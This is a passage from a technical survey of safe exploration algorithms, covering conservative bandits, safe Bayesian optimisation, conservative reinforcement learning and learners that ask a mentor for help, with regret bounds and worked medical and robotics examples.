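When the second test succeeds, the base learner leads the fallback by more than 4B − B = 3B. When the first test ends a phase, U is at most 2B, because a single round can add no more than B. Suppose B is 8 and L is 1. Successful phases with weights of 1/8 and 1/4 gain more than 3 + 6 = 9 in total. If the next phase, with a weight of 1/2, then fails, it loses at most 8, so the earlier gains cover the loss. The worst case is a failure in the first phase at a given budget, which loses at most 2L.

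Since the budget doubles each time, the number of different budgets grows only with log T, and so does regret to the fallback. For single-component actions, δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the theorem limits this regret to 56. Its bound on adversarial regret to the best action is much less useful at this scale. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, the bound for two actions would stay above the largest possible loss for more than a hundred billion rounds. The theorem is strong evidence that DUET protects the fallback but gives little information about how quickly DUET learns in practice.

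### What happens in a single run

When an investor can divide a fixed stake between the base learner and the fallback, phased aggression limits her loss in every run. A doctor can't give a patient one-sixteenth of a treatment, so she has to choose at random, and the limit then holds only on average over her choices. Under bandit feedback, the ledger adds up estimated losses, which also match the true losses only on average. Hu and colleagues state that DUET has no guarantee for individual runs.

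An algorithm can have low expected regret and still fail severely in rare runs. Suppose it ends 10 recoveries ahead of the fallback in 99 runs out of 100 and 990 behind in the other. Its expected regret is zero. A run can also fall behind by chance when the treatments are equally good. Suppose two treatments each cure half of the patients, with independent outcomes, and the algorithm gives 10,000 patients one treatment where the fallback would have given the other. Expected regret is again zero, but about one run in six ends more than 70 recoveries behind.

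The guarantees also apply at a time fixed in advance, not at the worst moment of the run. Conservative UCB satisfies its constraint in every round with high probability, but that constraint concerns average rewards and allows a much larger total loss. If a clinic had to close once it fell 50 recoveries behind its usual results, its managers could not tell from a bound on expected regret how likely that is.

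## Safety limits in each round and in environments with states

A doctor who meets the conservative constraint may still give a patient a treatment that she expects to fail, because earlier patients on the standard treatment have built up the budget for it. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) contrasts such history-dependent limits with stage-wise ones, which apply to each round regardless of earlier rounds. A stage-wise limit often concerns a harm other than lost reward. For example, a drug may relieve a symptom well but cause too many side effects. If τ is the highest acceptable expected harm, the expected harm of the action in each round must be at most τ.

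A stage-wise limit makes the learner depend much more on its hypothesis class. Saving up budget for an experiment, as Conservative UCB does, doesn't help. If the drugs are unrelated, the doctor learns nothing about one drug's side effects from data on another, so she can never show that an untried drug is safe. She needs a model that connects the drugs she has tried to those she hasn't.

### Growing a set of safe actions

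Linear models provide such a connection. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, assume that an action's expected loss is linear in its features, with an unknown coefficient vector μ, and that the safety limit depends linearly on the same vector. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works as follows:

1. The learner knows a maximum length for μ. It starts with the actions that would be safe for every μ up to that length, which are the ones close to zero.
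2. For a set number of rounds, it picks at random among these actions and observes the losses.
3. It computes a confidence set for μ and certifies every action that would be safe for all μ in the set.
4. It takes the certified action with the lowest loss that any μ in the set predicts, then returns to step 3.

The learner is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about performance. As the confidence set shrinks, more actions pass the safety test. If the best safe action is inside the safety limit by a known margin, regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If it is exactly on the limit, the bound rises to T^(2/3), because the learner cannot certify the action as safe while any uncertainty about it remains.

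The problem is easier when the limit is on the reward itself. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires every action the learner takes to have at least (1 − α) times the fallback's expected reward, r_b. The best action is at least as good as the fallback, so it exceeds the limit by at least α·r_b. The learner can therefore certify that the best action is safe once its uncertainty about that action's reward is smaller than α·r_b.

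To reduce the uncertainty safely, their algorithm blends the fallback action with a random direction of length 1. If q is the weight on the random direction and B the maximum length of the coefficient vector, the blend earns at least (1 − q)·r_b − q·B. This meets the limit when

q ≤ α·r_b/(r_b + B).

In one simulation, r_b was 0.5, B was 1 and α was 0.2, values that allow a random part of about 7%. The learner's expected reward started near 0.475, stayed above the limit of 0.4 and rose as the learner certified better actions. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, had already combined safe actions with exploratory ones, but their analysis allowed about √T fallback rounds. Moradipari and colleagues reduced this number to order log T.

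### What a small safety margin costs

When the best action may lie on the limit, the cost of safety depends on the fallback's margin m = τ − c₀, where c₀ is the fallback's expected cost. Suppose a promising action has a true cost of τ, but the learner can only show that its cost is at most τ + w. If the learner takes this action with probability p and the fallback otherwise, its certified cost is

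(1 − p)·c₀ + p·(τ + w) ≤ τ, which means that p·w ≤ (1 − p)·m.

If it experiments as much as this allows, it takes the fallback with probability 1 − p = p·w/m. The quantity p·w is the uncertainty that the learner expects to meet in the round, and in a linear model with d features these uncertainties add up to about d√T. If rewards are at most 1 and the fallback earns r₀, each fallback round loses at most 1 − r₀. The total extra regret is therefore of order

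((1 − r₀)/m)·d√T,

which matches the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues.

Suppose a doctor must ensure that at most 10% of her patients have serious side effects, and she can only show that a new drug's rate is below 20%. If the standard drug's rate is 5%, she can give the new drug to up to a third of her patients. If the standard drug's rate is 9%, she can give the new drug to only one in eleven.

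The limit then holds on average over the doctor's random choice, so a patient who gets the new drug may face a 20% risk. Pacchiano and colleagues treat this as a weaker constraint than one on the action actually taken. Blending can satisfy the stronger constraint only if the blend is a real action, such as an intermediate dose. But the weaker constraint needs no model connecting the drugs. If the standard drug has a 5% risk, the doctor can assume that an untried drug harms everyone and still give it to about 5% of her patients.

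### When the safe set relies on a wrong class

A learner that uses a wrong class can certify a harmful action before it has any data to correct the mistake. Suppose the risk of a side effect is 0.1x for doses x up to 0.5, then rises by 0.01 for every further 0.01 of dose, and the limit on risk is 0.08. A doctor who has tried only doses up to 0.5 finds that a straight line fits perfectly. Once the noise margin is small, she certifies doses up to nearly 0.8, where the true risk is 0.35. With a cumulative limit, CLUCB2 could register such a loss and return to the fallback to make up for it. With a per-round limit, later caution can't make up for the violation, because the patient has already had the dose.

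The same applies to more elaborate linear classes. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) assumes that many related tasks share a small set of underlying features, so each task needs less data. If one task doesn't share those features, data from the others can make that task's safety estimates wrong.

A weaker assumption gives more protection. Suppose the doctor assumes only that risk never rises by more than 0.01 per 0.01 of dose, a property called Lipschitz continuity. From a dose of 0.5 with a risk of 0.05, she can certify doses up to 0.53. The risk there is 0.08, exactly the limit, so she stops. But if the straight line is right, her progress is slow. Without noise, ten such steps would take her from 0.5 to only about 0.70, although 0.8 is safe.

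SafeOpt, a widely used method for tuning robots and medical devices, uses a richer class as well as a Lipschitz constant. It models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every input. Its confidence bounds require a known limit on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all the implementations they knew of used heuristic bounds instead, which invalidates the safety guarantee. Bounds that are too narrow lead to unsafe choices, and overly wide ones can stop exploration.

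Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies inputs as safe using only past measurements, a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant. The Gaussian process only chooses among the certified inputs, so a wrong model can slow learning but not make it unsafe. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that a Lipschitz constant is itself hard to know. That paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice while they rely on a norm bound.

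A learner can also allow a limited number of violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that adjusts its level of caution based on the violations it observes. In tests without noise, it kept the violation rate below the target whatever shape of Gaussian process it assumed. A 10% target over 50 rounds would permit five violations, which may be acceptable when a violation means an uncomfortable device setting but not when it means a fatal dose.

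### Returning to the fallback from a different state

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit problem. In each step, the learner sees the current state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the learner's expected reward and the probability of each possible next state.

In an MDP, returning to the fallback offers less protection. Suppose the standard antibiotic cures half of the patients who receive it first. If an experimental drug has made patients' infections resistant, switching back may cure only one in five of them. The fallback's record describes how it performs in the states it normally leads to, but exploration can take the learner to other states.

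Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of conservative exploration in this setting. Their constraint compares the expected reward of the policies that the learner has used, in the order it used them, with (1 − α) times what the fallback would have earned from the start. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, divides the run into episodes:

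1. It computes a confidence set of MDPs from all the data so far, including data from the fallback.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of these MDPs.
3. It computes a pessimistic average reward for that policy, and an allowance for the reward it may lose by starting in a bad state.
4. If the certified total meets the constraint, it follows the new policy for the episode. Otherwise it follows the fallback.

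Leaving out small numerical errors, the test is

Σ (T_j·g_j − s_j) ≥ (1 − α)·(t·g_b + s_b),

where the sum includes the proposed episode. T_j is the length of episode j, g_j the pessimistic average reward of its policy and s_j the allowance. The fallback's average reward g_b and allowance s_b are known, and t is the total number of steps. An episode can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the learner can plan for the longest possible case.

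The allowance applies to fallback episodes too, because the fallback may have to start from a bad state. In the inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues simulated, g_b was 0.565 and s_b was 0.651. With α = 0.1, a fallback episode has to last 12 steps before it adds anything to the certified budget.

This helps explain why the fallback phase can last longer than in a bandit. Since episodes lengthen by at most one step, a run of T steps has at least about √(2T) of them, and their allowances add up to order √T. Each fallback step earns back only α·g_b. The bound on fallback steps accordingly contains the term

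(D + Υ)·√(SAT)/(α·g_b),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the purpose, and Υ is the corresponding time under the worst policy. Total regret is still of order √T, as it is without the constraint.

Υ has to be finite, so every policy must eventually be able to get from any state to any other. This assumption excludes environments where an action can do permanent damage. Those environments need a different safeguard, such as asking a mentor before acting.

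In 100 simulated runs of the inventory problem, CUCRL2 always met the constraint, while its unconstrained counterpart often broke it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The version of CUCRL2 used in these runs re-evaluated old policies with the latest data, which improves performance, but the regret proof doesn't cover this change.

The certificate relies on a class of MDPs with a known, finite set of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails if the doctor's description of a patient leaves out earlier drugs. In her data, the standard antibiotic works well for patients who never had the experimental drug, and the model predicts the same success for patients who did, so the certified total can be too high even with unlimited data.

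Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, certify safety without a transition model. They estimate a new policy's reward by reweighting past data, and they cap very large weights. The policies must overlap enough, with a known limit on how much they differ. This replaces an assumption about the environment with one about the policies, which the user can enforce by design.

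### A limit in every episode

If the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, damage from one episode cannot carry over to the next. Garcelon and colleagues show that the number of fallback episodes then grows only as log T. But the learner can still save budget in some episodes and then perform very badly in a later one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires every episode to have an expected reward of at least γ. The paper's example is a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk.

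Their algorithm, StepMix, considers policies that follow the fallback for the first h steps of an episode and an optimistic policy afterwards. It finds the smallest h whose certified reward is at least γ, then mixes that policy with the slightly bolder one that leaves the fallback a step earlier. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 1.8 and the certified rewards are these:

| Steps on the fallback | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
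|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified reward | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

StepMix follows the fallback in the first step and the optimistic policy in the last. In the second step, it takes the optimistic action with probability 1/3, which brings the certified reward to exactly 1.8. A simpler version, EpsMix, randomly picks either the fallback or the optimistic policy for the whole episode. It meets the safety limit on average over that choice, so the reward of the policy it picks may fall below γ.

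The next table compares regret over K episodes of H steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Δ₀ is how much less the fallback earns per episode than the best policy, and κ is how much less the learner may earn than the fallback. For the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, r is the lowest reward in any step, and the extra term omits factors of H, S and A. Li and colleagues report the figures for Budget-Exploration and DOPE, which other researchers developed.

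| Algorithm | Limit applies to | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Garcelon and colleagues, with resets | Total reward | √(H³SAK) + 1/(αr·(Δ₀ + αr)) |
| Budget-Exploration | Total reward | √(H³SAK) + H³SA·Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) |
| StepMix | Reward in each episode | √(H³SAK) + H³SA·Δ₀·(1/κ² + S/κ) + H³S²A |
| DOPE | Any cost in each episode | √(H⁶S²AK)/κ |

For StepMix, the constraint adds regret that doesn't grow with K, apart from logarithms. In DOPE's bound, a small κ makes the main term larger. The reason is probably the same as in linear bandits. The best policy always exceeds a minimum on reward by κ + Δ₀, but it may exactly meet a limit on some other cost, so the learner needs the fallback as long as any uncertainty remains.

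Li and colleagues say their extra term matches the lower bound for the weaker, cumulative limit up to a constant. But the ratio of 1/κ² to 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 6 when Δ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1. So the extra term may be noticeably larger with a limit in every episode than with a cumulative one when the fallback is poor and the tolerance is small. StepMix's certificate also relies on a finite set of correctly described states, so missing information about a patient can invalidate it in the same way.

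### Starting from a policy prior

Robots rarely have a small, finite set of states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which learns a model of continuous movements and starts from a cautious policy, called the prior, trained in a simulator or on old data. The learner must keep the expected total cost of every episode at or below τ.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the prior afterwards. It takes the action if the sum is below τ and otherwise hands control to the prior. With τ = 10, a cost so far of 6 and no discounting, it accepts an action with an estimated remaining cost of 3.5 but rejects one with 4.2. This addresses the weakness of returning to a fallback, because the estimate covers what the prior can still achieve after the action.

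SOOPER improves its policy in a simulation based on the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the safety test would fail, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point. The learner therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can earn more without it. An extra reward for visiting uncertain states improves the model, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and allows more actions.

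With high probability, every episode meets the limit, and regret after N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from the data. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, a kind of bound that is also a problem for SafeOpt. It also requires the prior to be safe under every model the learner initially considers possible, and its true cost to be limited in all states.

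Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. It stayed within the safety limit on all five and performed about as well as, or better than, every other method that did. It also remained safe when it controlled a pole on a cart from camera images, and when its prior came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior's reward over five training runs and stayed within the limit throughout.

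These experiments replaced the class in the theorem with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, and SOOPER switches to the prior too late. Counting the costs already incurred limits the damage somewhat, because an unexpectedly high cost triggers the prior at the next step. But by then the car may be heading for a tyre too fast for any policy to avoid it. The results also concern average costs, usually over 128 simulated runs, so they don't rule out a crash in a single run.

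### Searching for a safer fallback first

A learner whose fallback has a small margin can look for a better fallback before it tries to improve its reward. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies episodes in which an adversary may change the losses arbitrarily, while the distribution of safety costs and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The learner must keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode. It knows a fallback with margin m, but not the largest margin that any policy achieves, ρ, which may be much larger.

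An earlier algorithm, S-OPS, chooses at random between the fallback and an exploratory policy at the start of each episode, using the mixing rule derived above. Suppose the limit is 1 and the certified cost of the exploratory policy is 1.4. S-OPS can then explore in 20% of episodes if the fallback's cost is 0.9, and in 56% if it is 0.5.

The new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses this rule to search for a fallback with a larger margin. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin. When the pessimistic estimate reaches half the optimistic estimate of ρ, it adopts the candidate as its new fallback and runs S-OPS from there. If the original fallback already passes this test, MA-OPS keeps it.

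Zuo and Stradi prove that S-OPS has regret of order √T/m over T episodes, while MA-OPS achieves

√T/ρ + 1/(m·ρ),

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. If m is 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and T is a million, this reduces the rate from 100,000 to 11,000.

No safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, m and ρ. The term 1/(m·ρ) arises because the learner may face two attractive actions without knowing which is safe. To be safe in both cases, it can try them with probability only about m/ρ. Each trial provides information of order ρ², so each episode provides about m·ρ, and the learner needs about 1/(m·ρ) episodes to find out which action is safe.

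The theorem is more useful for comparing margins than for predicting losses. With 20 states, three actions, five steps per episode and the same margins, the main term of the full bound is about 8.7 million after a million episodes, even without constants. This exceeds the largest possible loss of 5 million.

MA-OPS allows arbitrary losses, so a wrong assumption about how they arise cannot make it unsafe. But its certificate relies on a finite set of states, fixed transitions and a fixed distribution of costs. If a drug's side effects become more common over time, for example, the old cost estimates will be too low. Even the recorded cost of the fallback may then be wrong, and mixing in more of it won't restore the guarantee. As with EpsMix, the limit holds on average over the random choice of policy, so the policy used in an individual episode may be unsafe.

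### Safety under misspecified dynamics

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) accepts an exploratory plan only if it ends in a safe set under every model that the learner still considers plausible. This guarantees that the learner returns to a safe set only if the true dynamics are among those models.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that exploration can stay safe even if none of the learner's models is correct, provided that the worst outcome they predict is at least as dangerous as the true outcome for every relevant state and action. For example, a car that models every road as wet will brake earlier than necessary on a dry road, which is safe, but too late on an icy one. The learner can't verify this condition from its models alone, so someone has to know how bad the real dynamics could be.

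The learner can use such knowledge by adding a permanent allowance b for model error to every certified cost. If the best policy lies on the limit, the mixing rule then requires the learner to keep using the fallback with probability b/(m + b), however much data it collects. With b = 0.05, the learner uses the fallback in half of all episodes if the margin m is 0.05, and in one in five if m is 0.20. A safer fallback therefore also reduces how often the learner must use it to allow for a wrong model.

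## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Regret guarantees for environments with states usually require that the learner can recover from its mistakes or starts over after each episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of what goes wrong when neither holds. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round. Action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess. Over a million rounds, choosing at random gives an expected regret of about 500,000 in both environments, and no algorithm can do better in both.

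Standard algorithms keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Some guarantees obscure this because they measure regret from whatever state the learner has reached. Once the learner is in a trap, no action could help it, so it incurs no further regret.

A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask for help. A mentor offers a safe action, like the fallback policies used in Markov decision processes, but the learner doesn't know the mentor's policy in advance. Each answer therefore protects the learner in the current round and gives it information for later rounds, but deciding when to ask is difficult.

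### Learners that admit ignorance

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which a learner may decline to answer. An adversary can choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within a set tolerance or say "I don't know" and then observe the output. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound.

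With a finite hypothesis class and no noise, the procedure is simple:

1. The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the outputs it has observed.
2. If all the surviving hypotheses predict the same output, it gives that answer.
3. If they differ, it says "I don't know", observes the output and discards the hypotheses that were wrong.

Each admission of ignorance removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with |H| hypotheses makes at most |H| − 1 admissions. In the paper's example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 90 ways to assign these two roles, so the learner admits ignorance at most 89 times while predicting whether any of the 1,024 possible groups of patrons will fight.

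A learner that refuses to guess can need many more observations. Suppose an output is "yes" only when certain of n yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that isn't can have to admit it doesn't know the answer on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million admissions.

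The procedure can also fail silently. Suppose a doctor believes that a drug harms patients with exactly one of four conditions: kidney disease, liver disease, asthma or diabetes. In fact it harms patients with kidney disease and patients with asthma. The harm appears only years later, but a specialist can predict it.

| Patient has | Surviving hypotheses | Doctor's response | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
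| Kidney and liver disease | All four | Asks | Harmful |
| Kidney disease and asthma | Kidney, liver | Asks | Harmful |
| Asthma | Kidney | Gives the drug | Harmful |

After the second patient, only one hypothesis remains, so the doctor never asks again and harms every patient who has only asthma. Li and colleagues point out that a learner can recognise a wrong class when no hypothesis survives. But this never happens with yes-or-no outputs. The learner asks only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them is always right and survives. The limit on questions holds even when the class is wrong, so the learner stops asking whether or not it has found the truth.

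Random checks would help, but slowly. If the doctor also asked about 1% of patients chosen at random, she would see an average of about 100 patients with asthma alone before a check revealed the mistake.

A learner can hedge among several classes by running one such learner for each. It asks the mentor when any of them is unsure or when two of them disagree, and it drops any that made a wrong prediction. In the paper's example, one class contains straight lines and the other contains distances from an unknown point. After the learner observes that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4, each class has one hypothesis left. For an input of 1, the line predicts 5/3 and the distance predicts 3, so the learner asks and learns that the answer is 3. With k classes, these disagreements add at most k − 1 questions. If both classes had predicted the same wrong answer, the learner would not have asked.

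### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's learner can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an adviser. When it delegates, it observes what the adviser does and what happens next. It has a finite set of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser's policy. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must have at least some minimum probability of taking an optimal action in every state.

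The learner uses the adviser's habits as evidence of safety:

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, it goes ahead, and otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

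The last step stops remote possibilities from causing endless delegation, but it carries a small risk of discarding the truth. The adviser can be quite poor at earning reward. In a bandit problem without traps, even an adviser who acts at random meets the conditions, so the learner can do far better than its adviser.

For rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ). Regret is of order h^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). With a horizon of a million steps, these come to about 32,000 and 32 before multiplying by the constants, which are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the adviser acts optimally at least 10% of the time, and recoverable errors lose little reward. The bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 64 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

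*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allows infinitely many hypotheses about the environment and more than one mentor. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the Bayesian agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After long experience of good rewards, the agent considers familiar behaviour safe but still thinks an untried plan could bring a large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1. If L is 100, this happens when the agent gives even its best plan about a 2% chance of leading permanently to a reward of −100.

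The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn strategies it would not try itself. In all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, it does nearly as well as its best mentor. It is also unlikely to cause any event with a simple description unless a mentor has caused it first. Its reliance on mentors declines slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random handovers alone still take up nearly a fifth of the agent's time after a million steps.

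Both methods assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If all the hypotheses that Kosoy's learner has not ruled out wrongly imply that the adviser might take a fatal action, the learner can take that action without asking.

### When the objective is to avoid catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner has no model of the environment and learns only the mentor's policy. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even with a payoff of 0.999 in every round, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

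Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The learner never observes payoffs, because people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. The learner's only information is the mentor's actions.

It relies on local generalization to decide when to ask. Replacing the mentor's action for input x with the mentor's action for input x′ changes the chance of survival on x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, a treatment that a specialist chose for one patient should be almost as safe for a very similar patient as the treatment the specialist would choose for that second patient.

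#### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some problems. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the other is slightly dangerous near the middle. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so the learner has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

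Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Together they reduce the learner's chance of survival to about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor always survives.

#### The positive result

The learner can do much better if it knows a suitable class that contains the mentor's policy. With two actions, a finite VC dimension d is enough if the inputs are spread out, meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure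 based on how many mistakes an adversary can force. The class of policies of the form "take action 1 if x is above c" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, uses this procedure:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each policy and draws an action according to the weights.
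2. It looks for the most similar stored input for which the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is more than r, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the action it drew.
4. In a random share of rounds, it also asks the mentor in order to lower the weights of policies that were wrong.

Suppose step 4 leads to k questions on average. If the class contains the mentor's policy, the learner takes at most about (T/k)·(d log T + 1/σ) wrong actions. Step 3 keeps the added risk of each one below L·r. With n features, the paper sets k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)), which gives

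total added risk of order L·T^(−1/(2n+2))·(d log T + 1/σ).

With the other quantities fixed, the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The total risk, not just the risk per round, shrinks as the planned number of rounds T grows, because the learner sets its thresholds according to T.

These rates depend heavily on the number of features. For a million rounds, the rate for questions is about 32,000 with one feature, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. Even with one feature and L, d and σ all equal to 1, the bound on added risk is about 0.47. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but a hospital could not rely on a bound that large.

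The learner doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure similarity correctly. If the risk of cancer rises sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, the learner must treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. Recognising unfamiliar inputs this reliably is still an open problem.

### When actions change later states

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. A learner that enters the trap while the mentor avoids it therefore loses reward in every remaining round.

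The algorithm stays the same. Local generalization now applies to transitions, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. The proof splits regret into two parts. One part comes from taking worse actions than the mentor in the states the learner reaches. The other comes from reaching worse states. Each wrong action can shift the distribution of future states by at most L·r, and such a shift can affect the reward in all remaining rounds. Regret is therefore at most about T times the total added risk, or

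L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d log T + 1/σ).

This grows more slowly than T, so average regret shrinks to zero. But with the same values as before, the bound is still about 470,000 after a million rounds. Kosoy's learner can outperform its adviser but needs a finite number of states. The learner of Plaut and colleagues can handle states it has never seen but is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

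### What asking costs

A learner that asks often may be safe but of little use. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) makes this trade-off explicit for contextual bandits. Its learner finds the action that LinUCB would take. If the upper and lower confidence bounds on that action's reward differ by at least w, the learner asks an expert. Otherwise it takes the action itself, and if the confidence sets contain the truth, the action's reward is within w of the best available.

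For linear models with d features, the number of questions is at most of order d²/w², ignoring logarithms, so halving w can quadruple the number of questions. If each question costs c, including losses from the expert's mistakes, the total loss is at most of order

c·d²/w² + w·T.

The best choice of w is about (c·d²/T)^(1/3). With ten features, a million rounds and c = 0.1, w is about 0.02 and the learner may ask 215,000 questions. The bound on its total loss is about 43,000, compared with 10,000 for LinUCB, which never asks. Asking improves the bound only when c is below about d/√T, here 0.01, and at that value the learner may ask in every round. By these bounds, asking rarely increases total reward, so its main benefit is protection from bad individual actions.

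Su and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated expert advice for about 300 rounds and averaged the results over five runs. On artificial data with truly linear rewards, the learner stopped asking the expert after about 100 rounds when it saw only the expert's action. It stopped after fewer than 30 rounds when it also saw the resulting reward, or when the expert predicted the reward of every action.

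The more detailed advice was less useful when the linear class was wrong. On real data from robot-assisted feeding, heart disease diagnosis and medical images, learners that imitated the expert's actions did better than the one that received predicted rewards for every action. This fits Banerjee and Gopalan's distinction between wrong values and wrong decisions, because a class can be too simple to predict rewards but still good enough to copy the expert's choices. On the medical images, the best linear reward model earned only 10% as much as the best linear classifier.

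### When the class does not contain the mentor's policy

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to be in the class. If the closest policy in the class instead differs from the mentor's in 1% of a million rounds, the learner may take 10,000 wrong actions. The similarity check still limits the added risk of each one, because it uses the mentor's actual answers. But with one feature, L = 1 and r = 0.001, these risks can add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

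A stricter check with r = 0.00001 would reduce the total to 0.1, but it would raise the number of questions needed to cover all the inputs from order 1,000 to order 100,000. With ten features, even r = 0.1 could require ten billion questions, so the learner might have to ask in every round.

A class can also be inadequate for learning from an expert even if it contains a policy as good as the expert's. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs classes of C policies in which the best policy earns as much reward as an optimal expert, but the expert's own policy is missing. Any algorithm needs on the order of C questions to the expert or C queries to a simulator to find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum. With 20 steps per episode, C can be about a million.

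In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove a more encouraging result for a learner that may stop or hand over control. The learner has an expert's demonstrations from one environment and must act in another with different dynamics. It also has recordings of the states the expert visited in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. A base policy acts as long as a small set of other policies, called validators, agrees with it. If the class is correct, the validators must fit the demonstrations exactly, but if it may be wrong, the algorithm tolerates some errors and penalises them.

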